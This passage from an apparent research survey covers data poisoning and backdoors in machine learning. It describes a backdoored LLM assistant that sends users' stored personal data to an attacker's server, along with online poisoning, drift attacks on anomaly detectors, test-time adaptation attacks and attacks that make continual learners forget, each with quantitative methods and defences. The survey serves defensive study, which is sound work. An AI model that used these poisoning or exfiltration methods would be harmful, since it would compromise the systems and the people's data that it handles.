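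No method of this kind can work for every task. If the true answers have no structure, the model's answers on other inputs reveal nothing about x*, and using the model gives the defender no advantage over training a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real systems. Nobody has yet identified a structure in open-ended writing or coding that would let a defender apply the approach to a large language model.

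### Limiting what a backdoored model can do

Limits on an agent's access work whether or not it has a backdoor. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built a backdoored assistant that looked up a user's stored personal details and sent them to the attacker's server in a request that looked like an ordinary search. The attack needs both access to the stored details and permission to contact the attacker's server, so removing either stops it. Zhang and Pei note that hosted services with strict lists of approved connections are less exposed, while agents that people run themselves often have both kinds of access.

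| Limit | What it can prevent | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An agent that can only read a calendar cannot delete files or transfer money | Misuse of access that the task requires |
| Isolation from secrets | The agent cannot leak passwords or keys that it cannot read | Leaks of private data that the task requires |
| A list of approved destinations | Direct transfers to an unknown server | Leaks through an approved service that outsiders can read |
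| Human approval of irreversible actions | Payments, deletions and password changes that the user did not request | Harmful actions that look routine to the reviewer |

Huang and colleagues told their agents to finish tasks without asking the user for confirmation, so their attack success rates apply to agents with no approval step. Approval would probably have stopped many of the money transfers if the reviewer saw the actual recipient and amount rather than just the agent's description. Approval works less well for frequent actions, because people tire of checking them. Sending data also needs approval, since nobody can reliably take back a leaked secret.

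None of this helps when the model's answer itself does the harm. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that uses an outside company's model to choose which returns to examine, and accepts the rest. A backdoor could make the model pass fraudulent returns from favoured people, even if the model had no access to money or secrets. The same is true of a face recogniser that mistakes an intruder for an employee, or a coding model that writes an exploitable flaw. The defender has to check the answers by other means. The tax authority could audit a random 5% of accepted returns, so that each fraudulent one would have a 5% chance of being examined even if the backdoor worked perfectly.

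## Poisoning a model that learns from a stream of data

A model that keeps learning after release can still be poisoned by new data, even if it was checked and repaired beforehand. In online poisoning, the attacker supplies or alters training data while the model is still learning, and may choose each poisoned example based on how the model responded to the last one. An attacker who poisons a fixed dataset cannot adjust in this way, and usually cannot control the order in which the model sees the examples.

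Much of the research is about simple models, for which researchers can calculate how much an attacker can achieve. There are fewer experiments on deep networks, and their results are more mixed.

### The attack as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated poisoning as a problem in optimal control, with the model as the system being steered and the poisoned examples as the controls. At step t, the model has weights θ_t and an honest example z_t arrives. The attacker replaces it with a_t, and the model learns from the replacement:

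θ_{t+1} = f(θ_t, a_t)

In gradient descent, f is the usual training step, taken on a_t. The attacker sees both θ_t and z_t before acting, so together these make up the state of the system. Each step has a cost:

cost_t = λ × (distance of θ_t from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change from z_t to a_t)

The attacker wants to minimise the total

cost_0 + γ × cost_1 + γ² × cost_2 + …

Here λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with keeping the changes small, and γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. The first term can describe many kinds of attack. It can measure the distance to a model the attacker wants, or reward distance from a good model. For a backdoor, it can be the loss on the inputs meant to trigger it. If the attacker wants the model to forget an earlier task, it could measure how well the model still performs that task.

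### How far ahead the attacker has to plan

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work does not know which examples will come next, so it samples likely ones from the examples seen so far and plans a sequence of changes. It makes only the first change, then plans again when the next example arrives.

In a small test, a model had to find the centres of two clusters of points, at −1 and +1, while an attacker tried to push its estimates to −3 and +3. The attacker's total cost over 500 steps was 3,643 with no attack and 1,265 when the attacker planned ahead. An attacker who knew all the future examples did only slightly better, at 1,256. A greedy attacker, who minimised the cost of each step separately, only reduced the total to 3,372. Unlike the greedy attacker, the planner accepted a high cost early on to make large changes, and then needed only small ones to hold the model in place.

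The researchers then ran ten tests on real data, using logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a clustering method. In seven tests, an attacker that planned 80 steps ahead did as well as the attacker who knew the future. In the other three, the researchers' limit of 24 hours of computing allowed planning only 20 steps ahead, and the attack was less effective. These models had at most 30 input features, so the same planning would be far harder against a deep network. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning did nearly as well in most tests and does not need a formula for the update rule, though it still sees the model's weights at every step.

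*Attacks on Online Learners* found that greedy attacks can be nearly optimal. This is compatible with the earlier result for greedy attacks because the greedy attacker in that study also considers the model's next state and gives it extra weight to stand in for all the later ones. In the study's linear simulations, the formula for this weight gives 50. An attacker can therefore avoid long-range planning, but only if it weights future effects correctly.

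Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker loses by estimating the future from past data. If ε is the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities of the examples, and C is the highest possible cost of one step, the extra cost is at most

γCε ÷ (1 − γ)²

This guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the bound is 9,900Cε, but the total cost can never exceed 100C, so the guarantee is only informative if ε is below about 1%. The experiments are better evidence that planning works.

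### Attacking the final model or every model along the way

The total cost covers the whole stream, but some attackers care only about the model at the end. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, separated the two cases. In what they call the semi-online setting, a developer trains on a stream and then uses only the final model, so the attacker maximises

error of the final model

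In the fully online setting, the model is in use while it learns, so the attacker maximises

error after step 1 + error after step 2 + … + error after the last step

Wang and Chaudhuri tested linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples. Their attacker knew the whole stream in advance, including its order, and could alter a limited number of examples as long as every feature stayed within a fixed range. The best online attack did more damage than flipping labels or an attack that ignored the order of the data.

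The best place for the poison depended on the attacker's aim. If the learner's step size was constant or shrank slowly, attacks on the final model put most of the poison near the end of the stream, where few later examples could correct it. Attacks on the whole run tended to put it near the start, to affect more of the models learned along the way, although on some datasets it was more spread out.

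When the step size shrank quickly, in proportion to 1/t, the attacks placed the poison near the start in both settings and did more damage, probably because the early examples account for most of the total step size. With that step size, the first 20 of 400 examples account for 55% of the sum of all step sizes, compared with 20% if the step size shrinks as 1/√t and 5% if it is constant. A developer who reduces the step size quickly to make a model stable therefore gives whoever supplies the first examples a lot of influence.

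The final model was also generally easier to attack than the whole run. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that the final model depends on fewer examples. They suggest averaging the weights over the second half of training so far, but did not test this.

### A detector that follows its data

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when activity looks abnormal. Normal activity changes over time, so the detector has to keep learning, and an attacker can try to train it to treat an attack as normal.

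Consider a detector that stores a centre c and accepts any point within a distance r of it. After accepting a point, it moves the centre a fraction α of the way towards that point. Suppose that all clean points lie at 0 and that a share ν of the traffic comes from an attacker, who always places points at c + r, the furthest position the detector accepts.

Each hostile point moves the centre forward by αr, and each clean point pulls it back by αc. The average movement per point is

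ν × αr − (1 − ν) × αc

This is zero when

c = νr ÷ (1 − ν)

With 10% hostile traffic, the centre settles at r/9, and the detector then accepts points up to about 1.11r from the clean data. Continuing the attack does not move the centre any further. The value of α affects only how fast the centre moves. With α = 0.001, it covers half the distance to r/9 in about 770 points.

The limit rises with the share of hostile traffic and reaches r when ν is 50%. If the centre moves beyond r, the detector rejects the clean points at 0 because they are too far away. Clean points then no longer pull the centre back, and every hostile point moves it another αr. With 60% hostile traffic and α = 0.001, the centre passes r after about 2,750 points.

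Real clean points are spread out, which can make the detector fail much sooner. Suppose half of them lie at −0.95r and half at +0.95r. Their average is still 0, so the same formula applies at first. But once the centre has moved by more than 0.05r, the detector rejects the points at −0.95r, which were pulling it back. The clean points it still accepts are all on the attacker's side and pull the centre further that way. Hostile traffic of 5% moves the centre far enough to cause this, since 0.05 ÷ 0.95 is just over 0.05.

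Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved that νr ÷ (1 − ν) is also the limit on the average position of the centre when clean points are spread around the starting centre, provided that the detector accepts them all. They then dropped this condition and added a safeguard. If the detector starts to reject more than a share p of clean points, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a time. The limit becomes

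r × (ν + p(1 − ν)) ÷ ((1 − ν)(1 − p))

With 10% hostile traffic and p = 0.5%, this is 0.117r, compared with 0.111r before. The safeguard therefore prevents the runaway without letting the attacker shift the detector much further. In the example with two groups of clean points, it would act as soon as the detector stopped accepting one of the groups.

Both proofs assume that the average of the clean data stays at the starting centre. This is a serious limitation because drift is the main reason to update a detector. If normal activity changed quickly, the detector could reject many clean points and return to an outdated centre even without an attack.

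### Memory and real web traffic

A detector that never discards old data is much harder to move. Suppose the attacker controls all the incoming traffic, and the detector starts with n points. If it keeps only the latest n points, or otherwise gives new points a constant weight of 1/n, the attacker needs roughly Dn points to move the centre by D times r. If it remembers everything, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the attacker needs at least

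n × (e^D − 1)

With 1,000 starting points, moving the centre by 3r takes about 3,000 hostile points in the first case and at least 19,000 in the second. But a detector that keeps every point also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data. Kloft and Laskov tried discarding the stored point nearest to each new one, to keep the stored points more varied. This did not help much, and with many features it could be less secure.

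They also tested 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of exploit, which are requests designed to attack a server. They used each exploit's distance to the edge of the region the detector accepts to calculate how much of the traffic an attacker would need to control before the detector accepted the exploit. The results ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. They then simulated the attack for one exploit with a calculated threshold of 15.2%. It failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

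These thresholds are low because the exploits already resembled normal requests, lying only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the acceptance boundary. Still, generating 5% of a busy website's requests may be expensive, and that much traffic from one source could itself attract attention.

### Attack strength and the final error

The same balance between honest and hostile data appears when an attacker changes labels. *Attacks on Online Learners* studied a "student" model that learns from a "teacher", which supplies the correct labels. The attacker moves each label a fraction a of the way from the correct value to a value they have chosen:

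altered label = (1 − a) × correct label + a × attacker's label

With very large batches, a linear student ends up the same fraction a of the way towards the model that the attacker wants. The attacker therefore chooses a to minimise

½(1 − a)² + ½Ca²

where the first term is the remaining distance to the goal and C is the price of altering labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives Ca = 1 − a, so

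a = 1 ÷ (1 + C)

This is also the student's final error, on a scale where 0 means it matches the correct labels and 1 means it matches the attacker's. A strong attacker has a low C. The error rises smoothly as C falls, from 0.1 at C = 9 to 0.5 at C = 1.

Accuracy, by contrast, can drop suddenly. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker wants every answer reversed. The student's scores are then 1 − 2a times the teacher's, so their signs stay correct as long as a is below one half. Accuracy is still perfect at C = 1.1, where a is 0.48, but every answer is wrong at C = 0.9, where a is 0.53. A developer would get no warning from accuracy alone, but could see the attack building up by also tracking the size of the errors on trusted examples.

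With smaller batches, accuracy drops more gradually, but a greedy attacker moves the student further. At C = 1, the final error is 0.75 with one example per batch, 0.55 with ten, and 0.5 with very large batches. When a batch has only one example, the attacker can fit the change to it, whereas a single value of *a* for a larger batch has to work on average across all its examples. Setting *a* separately for each example restores the attacker's advantage in large batches.

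Attackers do much worse if they control only part of the data. When an attacker controls a share ρ of each large batch and does not account for the clean data in the rest, the penalty on the attack effectively rises from C to C ÷ ρ. At C = 1, cutting the attacker's share from all of the data to a tenth reduces the final error from 0.5 to about 0.09.

### The same label attack on deep networks

The study also tested three deep networks on real images. LeNet, a small image network, learned to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, and all of its weights could change during the attack. VGG11 and ResNet18 learned to distinguish cats from dogs, but only their last layer kept learning. In all three networks, accuracy collapsed once C fell below a critical value, as the theory predicts.

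The results for VGG11 and ResNet18 add less than they seem to, because training a single layer on top of fixed features is close to the simple models in the theory, and similar results are to be expected. LeNet is the only deep network tested in which all the layers were trained, and its results come from single runs on an easy task. The attacker could also see the weights and change every label in a batch. The study is good evidence that accuracy can hide a growing error, but it provides little evidence about how much poison a large modern network would tolerate.

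### Quiet preparation for one bad batch

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack to do great damage before anyone monitoring accuracy could react. It first prepares the model over many updates, keeping its accuracy nearly normal, so that one later batch will do unusual harm. They call this batch a trigger, but unlike a backdoor's trigger, it is training data and makes the model worse at everything.

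The method uses the same first-order rule that describes how clean training affects a backdoor, but with the inner product taken between the gradient on test data and the gradient on the new batch. For a clean batch, the two gradients usually point in similar directions, so the product is positive and the loss on test data falls. The preparatory updates move the weights to a point where the product for the chosen batch is strongly negative. With a step size of 0.1 and a product of −10, a single step raises the loss by about 1. Each preparatory update must also align with the gradient on clean data, which keeps accuracy from falling noticeably. According to *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), spreading the effect over many updates also avoids conspicuous changes to individual examples.

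Pang and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18, which they first trained on clean images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In one set of tests, the attacker could alter only the images. The other set simulated federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server, so the attacker could alter the updates directly.

| What the attacker altered | Preparation | Accuracy before the last batch | Accuracy after it |
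|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the last batch | No | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| All images in every batch | Yes | 81.2% | 70.1% |
| 10% of the images in every batch | Yes | 81.4% | 75.1% |
| The last update in federated learning | No | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Earlier updates in federated learning, with a clean last batch | Yes | 82.1% | 27.7% |

The collapse to 27.7% highlighted in the study's summary happened only when the attacker could alter the updates directly. The tests with altered images are closer to the situation of a company that collects data from users and calculates its own updates. In those tests, preparation still made the attack much more effective, but the last batch lowered accuracy by only about 6 to 11 percentage points. The attacker also needed to know the model's current weights.

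In the table's federated tests, the server limited the size of each update. A limit 100 times stricter kept accuracy at 81.0% after the same kind of attack, but strict limits also slow learning from honest participants.

A developer who tests every new version before releasing it would notice a sudden collapse and could restore the previous version. However, that version would already contain the preparation, so the same batch could break it again. The developer would have to discard the batch or return to a version from before the preparation began. That version may be hard to identify because accuracy barely changed during the preparation.

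### Models that adapt to the inputs they judge

Test-time adaptation lets a model adjust to new conditions, such as fog in a camera's images, without labels. The model updates itself using the inputs users want it to classify. If it processes inputs from several users together, one user's inputs can change the answers another user gets.

One way this happens is through batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales each internal value:

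rescaled value = (value − average) ÷ spread

The average and the spread (the standard deviation) normally come from the training data. Many adaptation methods recalculate them from the current batch. Suppose that a certain feature has an average of 1 and a spread of 1 among 190 ordinary images, and that one of these images has a value of 2. Its rescaled value is (2 − 1) ÷ 1 = 1. If an attacker adds ten images with a value of 21, the average of all 200 becomes

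(190 × 1 + 10 × 21) ÷ 200 = 2

The ordinary image's rescaled value is now 0, so the feature has disappeared even though the image itself hasn't changed. The attacker can change the model's answer by doing this to many features in many layers.

Some methods also update the weights, typically with a gradient step that makes the model more confident in its current answers. Hostile inputs can influence this step too, and the changed weights carry over to later batches.

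Wu, Jia and colleagues (*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, 2023) tested whether hostile images could make a model assign a chosen wrong label to somebody else's unaltered image. They used six adaptation methods and batches of 200 images. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with distortions such as noise and snow, ten hostile images in a batch succeeded 93% to 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar set of small images, ten succeeded 23% to 26% of the time and 40 succeeded 83% to 93% of the time.

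The attacker can also try to make the model less accurate overall. On ImageNet-C, 20 hostile images per batch raised the error rate on other people's images from 48% to 79% for the method that only recalculates averages and spreads.

That method also had the highest rates of targeted success, and Wu and colleagues mostly designed their hostile images without considering the weight updates. Much of the damage is therefore temporary. The model calculates new averages for the next batch, so only the changes to the weights are lasting poisoning. The part of the attack that works through the averages resembles an adversarial example that affects another input in the same batch.

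The attacker in these experiments also had unusual advantages. They knew the model's weights and could see the other users' images before designing their own, and in the main tests the hostile images did not have to look normal. The tests for *MedBN* (2024), a proposed defence, mostly gave the attacker even more knowledge, including the correct labels and the details of the defence. Assuming such a well-informed attacker is a sensible way to test a defence, but it makes the attack look easier than it would be for an ordinary user of an online service.

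Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, therefore studied a more limited attacker, who knows the model's starting weights, as anyone would for a popular open model, but not its current ones. The attacker cannot see other users' inputs and can only send their own while the model is adapting. To follow the model's changes, the attacker trains a copy to give the same answers as the live model. Poison designed with this copy worked about as well as poison designed with the live weights, so keeping the current weights secret may not help much if the starting weights are public.

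The attacker also has to use the copy to design the poison without any images from other users. Su and colleagues' attacker designs poison that harms the model's answers on the attacker's own images, while keeping the images' internal features close to normal. If these features resemble those of other users' images, the harm should spread to them. One version uses images that leave the model very uncertain, which disrupts methods that train the model to be confident. A developer can block this by ignoring uncertain inputs, so another version uses images that the model confidently gets wrong.

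The new attack did more damage than earlier ones under the same limits, but the adaptation methods were more robust than earlier studies had suggested. A developer can avoid the risk to other users by adapting the model to each input separately, although Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse.

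## Attacks that make a continual learner forget or misremember

The online attacks described so far mostly target a model whose task stays the same. A continual learner learns a sequence of different tasks, such as recognising new kinds of object, and often cannot keep the data from earlier ones. Training on a new task already tends to damage old abilities, and an attacker can worsen this damage or direct it at a chosen task.

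### Why networks forget, and two remedies

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different tasks share the same weights. To first order, a training step on a new task raises the loss on an old one whenever their gradients point in opposing directions. If the old examples are no longer available, nothing corrects this increase. Developers must therefore balance stability (keeping old abilities) against plasticity (being able to learn new ones).

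One remedy for forgetting is replay, in which the model trains on old examples again. These examples can come from stored real data or, if storage limits or privacy rules prevent that, from a second network, called a generator, that imitates the old data.

The other remedy is a penalty on changing weights that matter to old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common version, minimises

loss on the new task + λ × sum over all weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

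A weight's importance is the squared gradient of the old task's loss with respect to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a weight has the value 1 after the old task, and the new task's loss is w², which is lowest at 0. If λ × importance is 9, the sum of the new loss and the penalty is lowest at w = 0.9, so the weight hardly moves. If λ × importance is 0.1, the weight drops to 0.09.

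Both remedies can work in an attacker's favour. If a mislabelled example gets into the replay store, the model may train on it again during every later task. An insider can even do harm without altering any data. Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, worsened forgetting just by biasing which stored examples the model replayed. EWC, for its part, calculates importance from whatever data the model has learned, true or false. After a poisoned task, it can also protect the weights that link a trigger to a wrong answer. (Replay can preserve a backdoor too, as the P-Trojan experiments showed.)

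Attacks on continual learners can have three different outcomes, which show up in different tests.

| Outcome | Old task, ordinary inputs | Old task, inputs with the trigger | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster forgetting of a chosen task | Worse | No trigger needed | Mostly normal |
| A false association about an old task | Normal | The attacker's answer | Normal |
| Reduced ability to learn | Normal or worse | No trigger needed | Worse |

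### False memories

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) attacked a network that used EWC. Their attacker could alter training data and later add a trigger to test images, but had no access to the model. They used two versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Permuted MNIST has five tasks that all use the same ten digits, but each task shuffles the pixels in a different fixed order. Split MNIST has five tasks with two digits each.

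The attacker tried to reduce the model's accuracy on the first task by poisoning only later tasks, putting a small grey square on 1% of the images and giving them a wrong label. When the attacker poisoned only the fifth task of permuted MNIST, the model still classified 98% of ordinary first-task images correctly. Accuracy fell to 91% when half of the test images had the square, so the model classified about 85% of the marked images correctly. Poisoning all four later tasks reduced accuracy on marked images to about 39%.

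The model retained what it had learned about the old task, although Umer and colleagues describe the result as forgetting. A backdoor it had learned from other tasks also worked on the old task's images.

*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) reports much stronger results from a nearly invisible frame around the image, again in 1% of the last task's data. It tests three penalty methods and two kinds of generative replay. With EWC on rotated digits, accuracy on the first task fell from 88% without the attack to 10% on images with the frame. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, the two replay methods gave the attacker's answer for 99% and 100% of the marked images. To attack replay, the attacker also needed some images from the old task to hide among the new ones.

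Both studies always poisoned the last task, so the experiments show that these methods allow a model to learn a false association, but not that they preserve it as the model trains on later tasks. Umer and colleagues say that the model will not forget the false association over time. This is plausible given how EWC works, but they did not test it.

### Making a model forget a chosen task

The simplest way to erase an old task is to add some of its images to the new training data with wrong labels. The attack in Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, disguises this. It takes images from the new task, leaves their correct labels alone, and slightly changes their pixels until

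gradient from the altered new images ≈ gradient from mislabelled old images

Training depends on the data only through the gradient, so the altered images should have nearly the same effect as the mislabelled ones.

The best-informed attacker in the study knew the model's weights and the old task's data. The least informed attacker did not even know the model's architecture, but trained a substitute model on a sample of similar data from the old task. Liu and Ditzler attacked the last two of five tasks and measured accuracy on the first. The table gives the results for generative replay with 3% of the data poisoned.

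| Benchmark | No attack | PACOL, weights known | PACOL, architecture unknown | Mislabelled old images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 93.3% | 84.7% | 88.2% | 22.4% |
| Split digits | 87.1% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 8.9% |
| Split house numbers | 71.0% | 65.0% | 61.6% | 20.1% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 71.9% |

Whether the attacker knew the model made little difference. PACOL did far less damage than mislabelled images on most benchmarks and had almost no effect on CIFAR-10. Its advantage is being harder to filter out. In one test on digits, a simple outlier filter caught 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of PACOL's. On CIFAR-10, however, the same filter caught only about 10% of the mislabelled images, so an attacker there would have less need for PACOL.

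All of these attackers need data from the old task. *BrainWash* (2023) attacks penalty methods without it. The attacker has the trained model and the clean data of the latest task, and uses the model to reconstruct approximate examples of earlier tasks. The attacker doesn't need to know which method the developer uses against forgetting.

### Poisoning the generator

A developer who checks accuracy on the current task would notice crude poisoning. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, designed an attack that does its damage only after the developer has moved on:

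1. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the current task's images and gives them wrong labels. The trigger is different for every image.
2. The classifier learns to connect the wrong labels with the triggers, so it still classifies ordinary images correctly.
3. The generator fails to copy many of the varied triggers but keeps the wrong labels.
4. During the next task, the classifier trains on generated images that have wrong labels and no trigger, which damages what it knew about the old task.

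A fixed white square would not work because the generator copies it. With the varied triggers, only about 40% of the generated images were marked, even when 90% of the training images were.

The attacker can alter the current task's data but cannot see the real classifier, the generator or the replayed images, so they train a substitute classifier and generator. On split MNIST, accuracy on the current task stayed near 100% while accuracy on earlier tasks fell to about 25%. On split CIFAR-10, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to 0%, though replay had worked only moderately well there even without an attack. Filtering outliers from the replayed images helped a little, but accuracy on earlier split-MNIST tasks stayed below 50%.

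These results required poisoning 40% of the images. A quarter of all images had a trigger and a wrong label, and another 15% had the correct label and a trigger made for a different image. When each kind made up 5% of the images, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed above 70%. In a separate test with the same shares, where the attacker's substitute had a different architecture from the real classifier, accuracy fell to 35%. A worse substitute should not make an attack stronger, so the outcome probably depends heavily on details of the setup.

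The poisoned generator also produced noisier images, which may have caused some of the forgetting. Wrong labels may not explain all of it, because Kang and colleagues found that the share of generated images with wrong labels was not high, and a classifier can usually tolerate some label errors.

### An attacker who sees only one task

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who supplies the data for one task. The attacker cannot see the model or any other task, so they can't calculate gradients or target a particular old task. Instead, they blur the images in all or half of the task's classes and leave the labels correct. Blurring half the classes gives the model a misleading shortcut, since it can tell the blurred classes from the sharp ones without learning their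 content.

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, with additional tests on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Besides EWC, the researchers tested Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in the model's answers instead of its weights. The attacker poisoned the third of five tasks in CIFAR-10 and the fourth of six in Tiny ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on clean images after the final task.

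| Dataset and method | Attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LwF | None | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LwF | Blur all classes | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, LwF | Blur half the classes | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, LwF | None | 23.0% | 47.3% | 65.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, LwF | Blur all classes | 12.5% | 23.3% | 58.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, LwF | Blur half the classes | 17.5% | 33.9% | 62.0% |
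| CIFAR-10, EWC | None | 11.6% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-10, EWC | Blur all classes | 15.0% | 4.2% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, EWC | Blur half the classes | 3.7% | 16.7% | 24.9% |

With LwF, one poisoned task could lower accuracy on both earlier and later tasks. On CIFAR-100, blurring half the classes lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points on each. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that blurring half the classes harms later tasks more than blurring all of them, but the opposite was true on Tiny ImageNet. With EWC, the attack did not lower accuracy on later tasks, but this is weak evidence of robustness because EWC performed poorly even without an attack.

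The damage spreads because the model learns the poisoned task in isolation. When the researchers trained on all classes at once, the same blurring did not lower accuracy on the other classes. Storing 2,000 old examples gave similar protection. However, the attacker poisoned only one task, so every stored example from earlier tasks was clean, which a real developer could not assume.

The attacker also has to control nearly all the images in the affected classes. Blurring 80% of the images in half the classes did much less harm than blurring all the images in those classes. Such control would be unrealistic for a large training set, but one supplier might well provide all the data for a small update.

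A developer may not notice the problem, because they usually set aside part of the new data for validation. If the new data are blurred, so are the validation images, and the model does reasonably well on them.

The proposed defence saves a copy of the model before each task. After training, it runs the task's data through both versions and measures how far their average activations differ at each layer. If the total difference grows faster across the layers than it did for an early task assumed to be clean, the developer discards the update and restores the saved model.

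With the simplest threshold, this caught 80% of tasks with every class blurred and 60% of those with half the classes blurred, and it flagged about 2% of clean tasks. Pawlak and colleagues say 8% of their test tasks were poisoned, but their overall accuracy figures imply about 31%. If the share were 8%, between 70% and 76% of alarms would be correct, and the developer would lose a legitimate update with each false alarm.

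### Blocking what comes next

Lower accuracy on later tasks doesn't prove a lasting loss of the ability to learn. Pawlak and colleagues' main tests had only two tasks after the poisoned one, and final accuracy depends on both how well the model learned a task and how much of it the model later forgot.

*Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) studies attacks, called learning blockers, that are designed to stop a model from learning a particular task. In one, the attacker knows that the model will later learn the digit 9 and labels images of 2 as "9" beforehand. The real nines then conflict with what the model has learned, and its protection against forgetting makes the error harder to correct. The attacker must control one task's data and know the label of another. Four of the six attacks also require access to the model or a good copy of it.

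Kluss and Bunzel ran more than 4,480 simulations against three continual learning methods, using MNIST and split CIFAR-10. They report that an attacker can selectively hinder new learning and promote forgetting at the same time. This is evidence that an attacker can block a chosen task, but it doesn't show that an attacker can permanently damage a model's ability to learn.

### Was it an attack?

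Some forgetting is normal, so a drop in accuracy on an old task is not evidence of an attack by itself. A developer who has kept clean test examples from the old task could restore the earlier checkpoint, train it on comparable data from a trusted source, and calculate

excess forgetting = drop after the suspect data − drop after the trusted data

Several runs may be necessary to detect an attack that poisons little of the data. In Liu and Ditzler's test of EWC on rotated digits, accuracy on the first task was 63.2% (± 3.3) without an attack and 59.7% (± 2.2) when the best-informed attacker poisoned 1% of the data. These ranges overlap, so the drop is hard to distinguish from chance. With 5% poisoned, accuracy fell clearly, to 55.7% (± 1.9).

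The pattern of forgetting can also suggest an attack. When Liu and Ditzler added 3% mislabelled images to split MNIST, accuracy fell from 87% to 9% on the first task but only from 96% to 94% on the second. A sharp loss on one task but not on others learned around the same time is suspicious, though ordinary forgetting can also be uneven. Neither check would reveal a false association, because the model still classifies ordinary images correctly.

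### Continual learning as a game

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) models poisoning as a zero-sum game over a sequence of T tasks, in which the attacker tries to increase the model's error and the developer tries to reduce it. For each task, the developer chooses how strongly to penalise changes to each combination of weights. The attacker knows the current model and data, and can alter the data of some tasks within a budget M, which limits the average squared size of the changes in each attacked task. This resembles the control problem of online poisoning, except that the developer also chooses a strategy.

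Hu and Duan study when the model's error still shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows. This depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, the size of the attack budget, and whether the changes push the data in a consistent direction or average out to zero.

| Number of attacked tasks | Budget per attack | Average change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to T | Grows more slowly than T | Not zero | No guarantee |
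| Grows in proportion to T | Grows at least as fast as T | Any | No guarantee |
| Fixed | Any size | Any | Error can shrink to zero |
| Grows in proportion to T | Grows more slowly than T | Zero | Error can shrink to zero |

A model that estimates a single number shows why the first case is hopeless. Each update takes a weighted average:

new estimate = c × old estimate + (1 − c) × new label

where a stronger penalty means a larger c. If the true answer is 10 and the attacker adds 2 to every label, the average estimate approaches 12. The developer could prevent this by giving new data almost no weight, but then the model would never correct its own initial error. The poisoned data look exactly like honest data from a world in which the answer is 12, so no test of the data stream alone could reveal the attack. The proof has the attacker poison every task, however, and so doesn't settle what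 happens if they poison only a tenth of them.

If the attacker's changes have a mean of zero, the model can cancel them out by averaging, unless they grow too fast. The attacker adds at least about M/T to the expected squared error, where T is the number of tasks. With M fixed at 100, this lower bound falls from 1 after 100 tasks to 0.01 after 10,000. If M instead grows in proportion to T, the bound stays at 1.

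For a fixed number of attacks, Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification. A large change in the weights can mean that the latest task is poisoned, or that an honest task is correcting an earlier attack. The method therefore compares the last two updates and mathematically removes the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is too high, the developer discards both updates. With K attacked tasks, the remaining error is at most on the order of

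K² ÷ (εT)

where ε is the accepted chance of a false alarm somewhere in the sequence. Doubling the number of attacks quadruples this bound, and the developer needs four times as many tasks to compensate.

Hu and Duan address attacks that are frequent but limited and average out to zero. Discarding every suspicious task would leave nothing to learn from, so they adjust the penalty to protect the directions in which the attacker can do the most harm. In the special case they analyse, the attack's effect shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as with an earlier penalty, but with a smaller constant factor.

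### How far the theory applies to deep networks

The proofs of these two guarantees assume linear regression and an attacker who alters only labels. They also assume that the same true weights fit every task, so the tasks never really conflict. Because conflict between tasks is the main cause of catastrophic forgetting in deep networks, the theory is more informative about learning from poisoned data than about forgetting.

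Hu and Duan point out that very wide networks can behave almost linearly during training, and that many developers freeze a pretrained model and train only a linear layer on top. The theory fits the frozen-model case fairly well if the tasks are compatible. It is much less accurate for a network whose internal features change from task to task.

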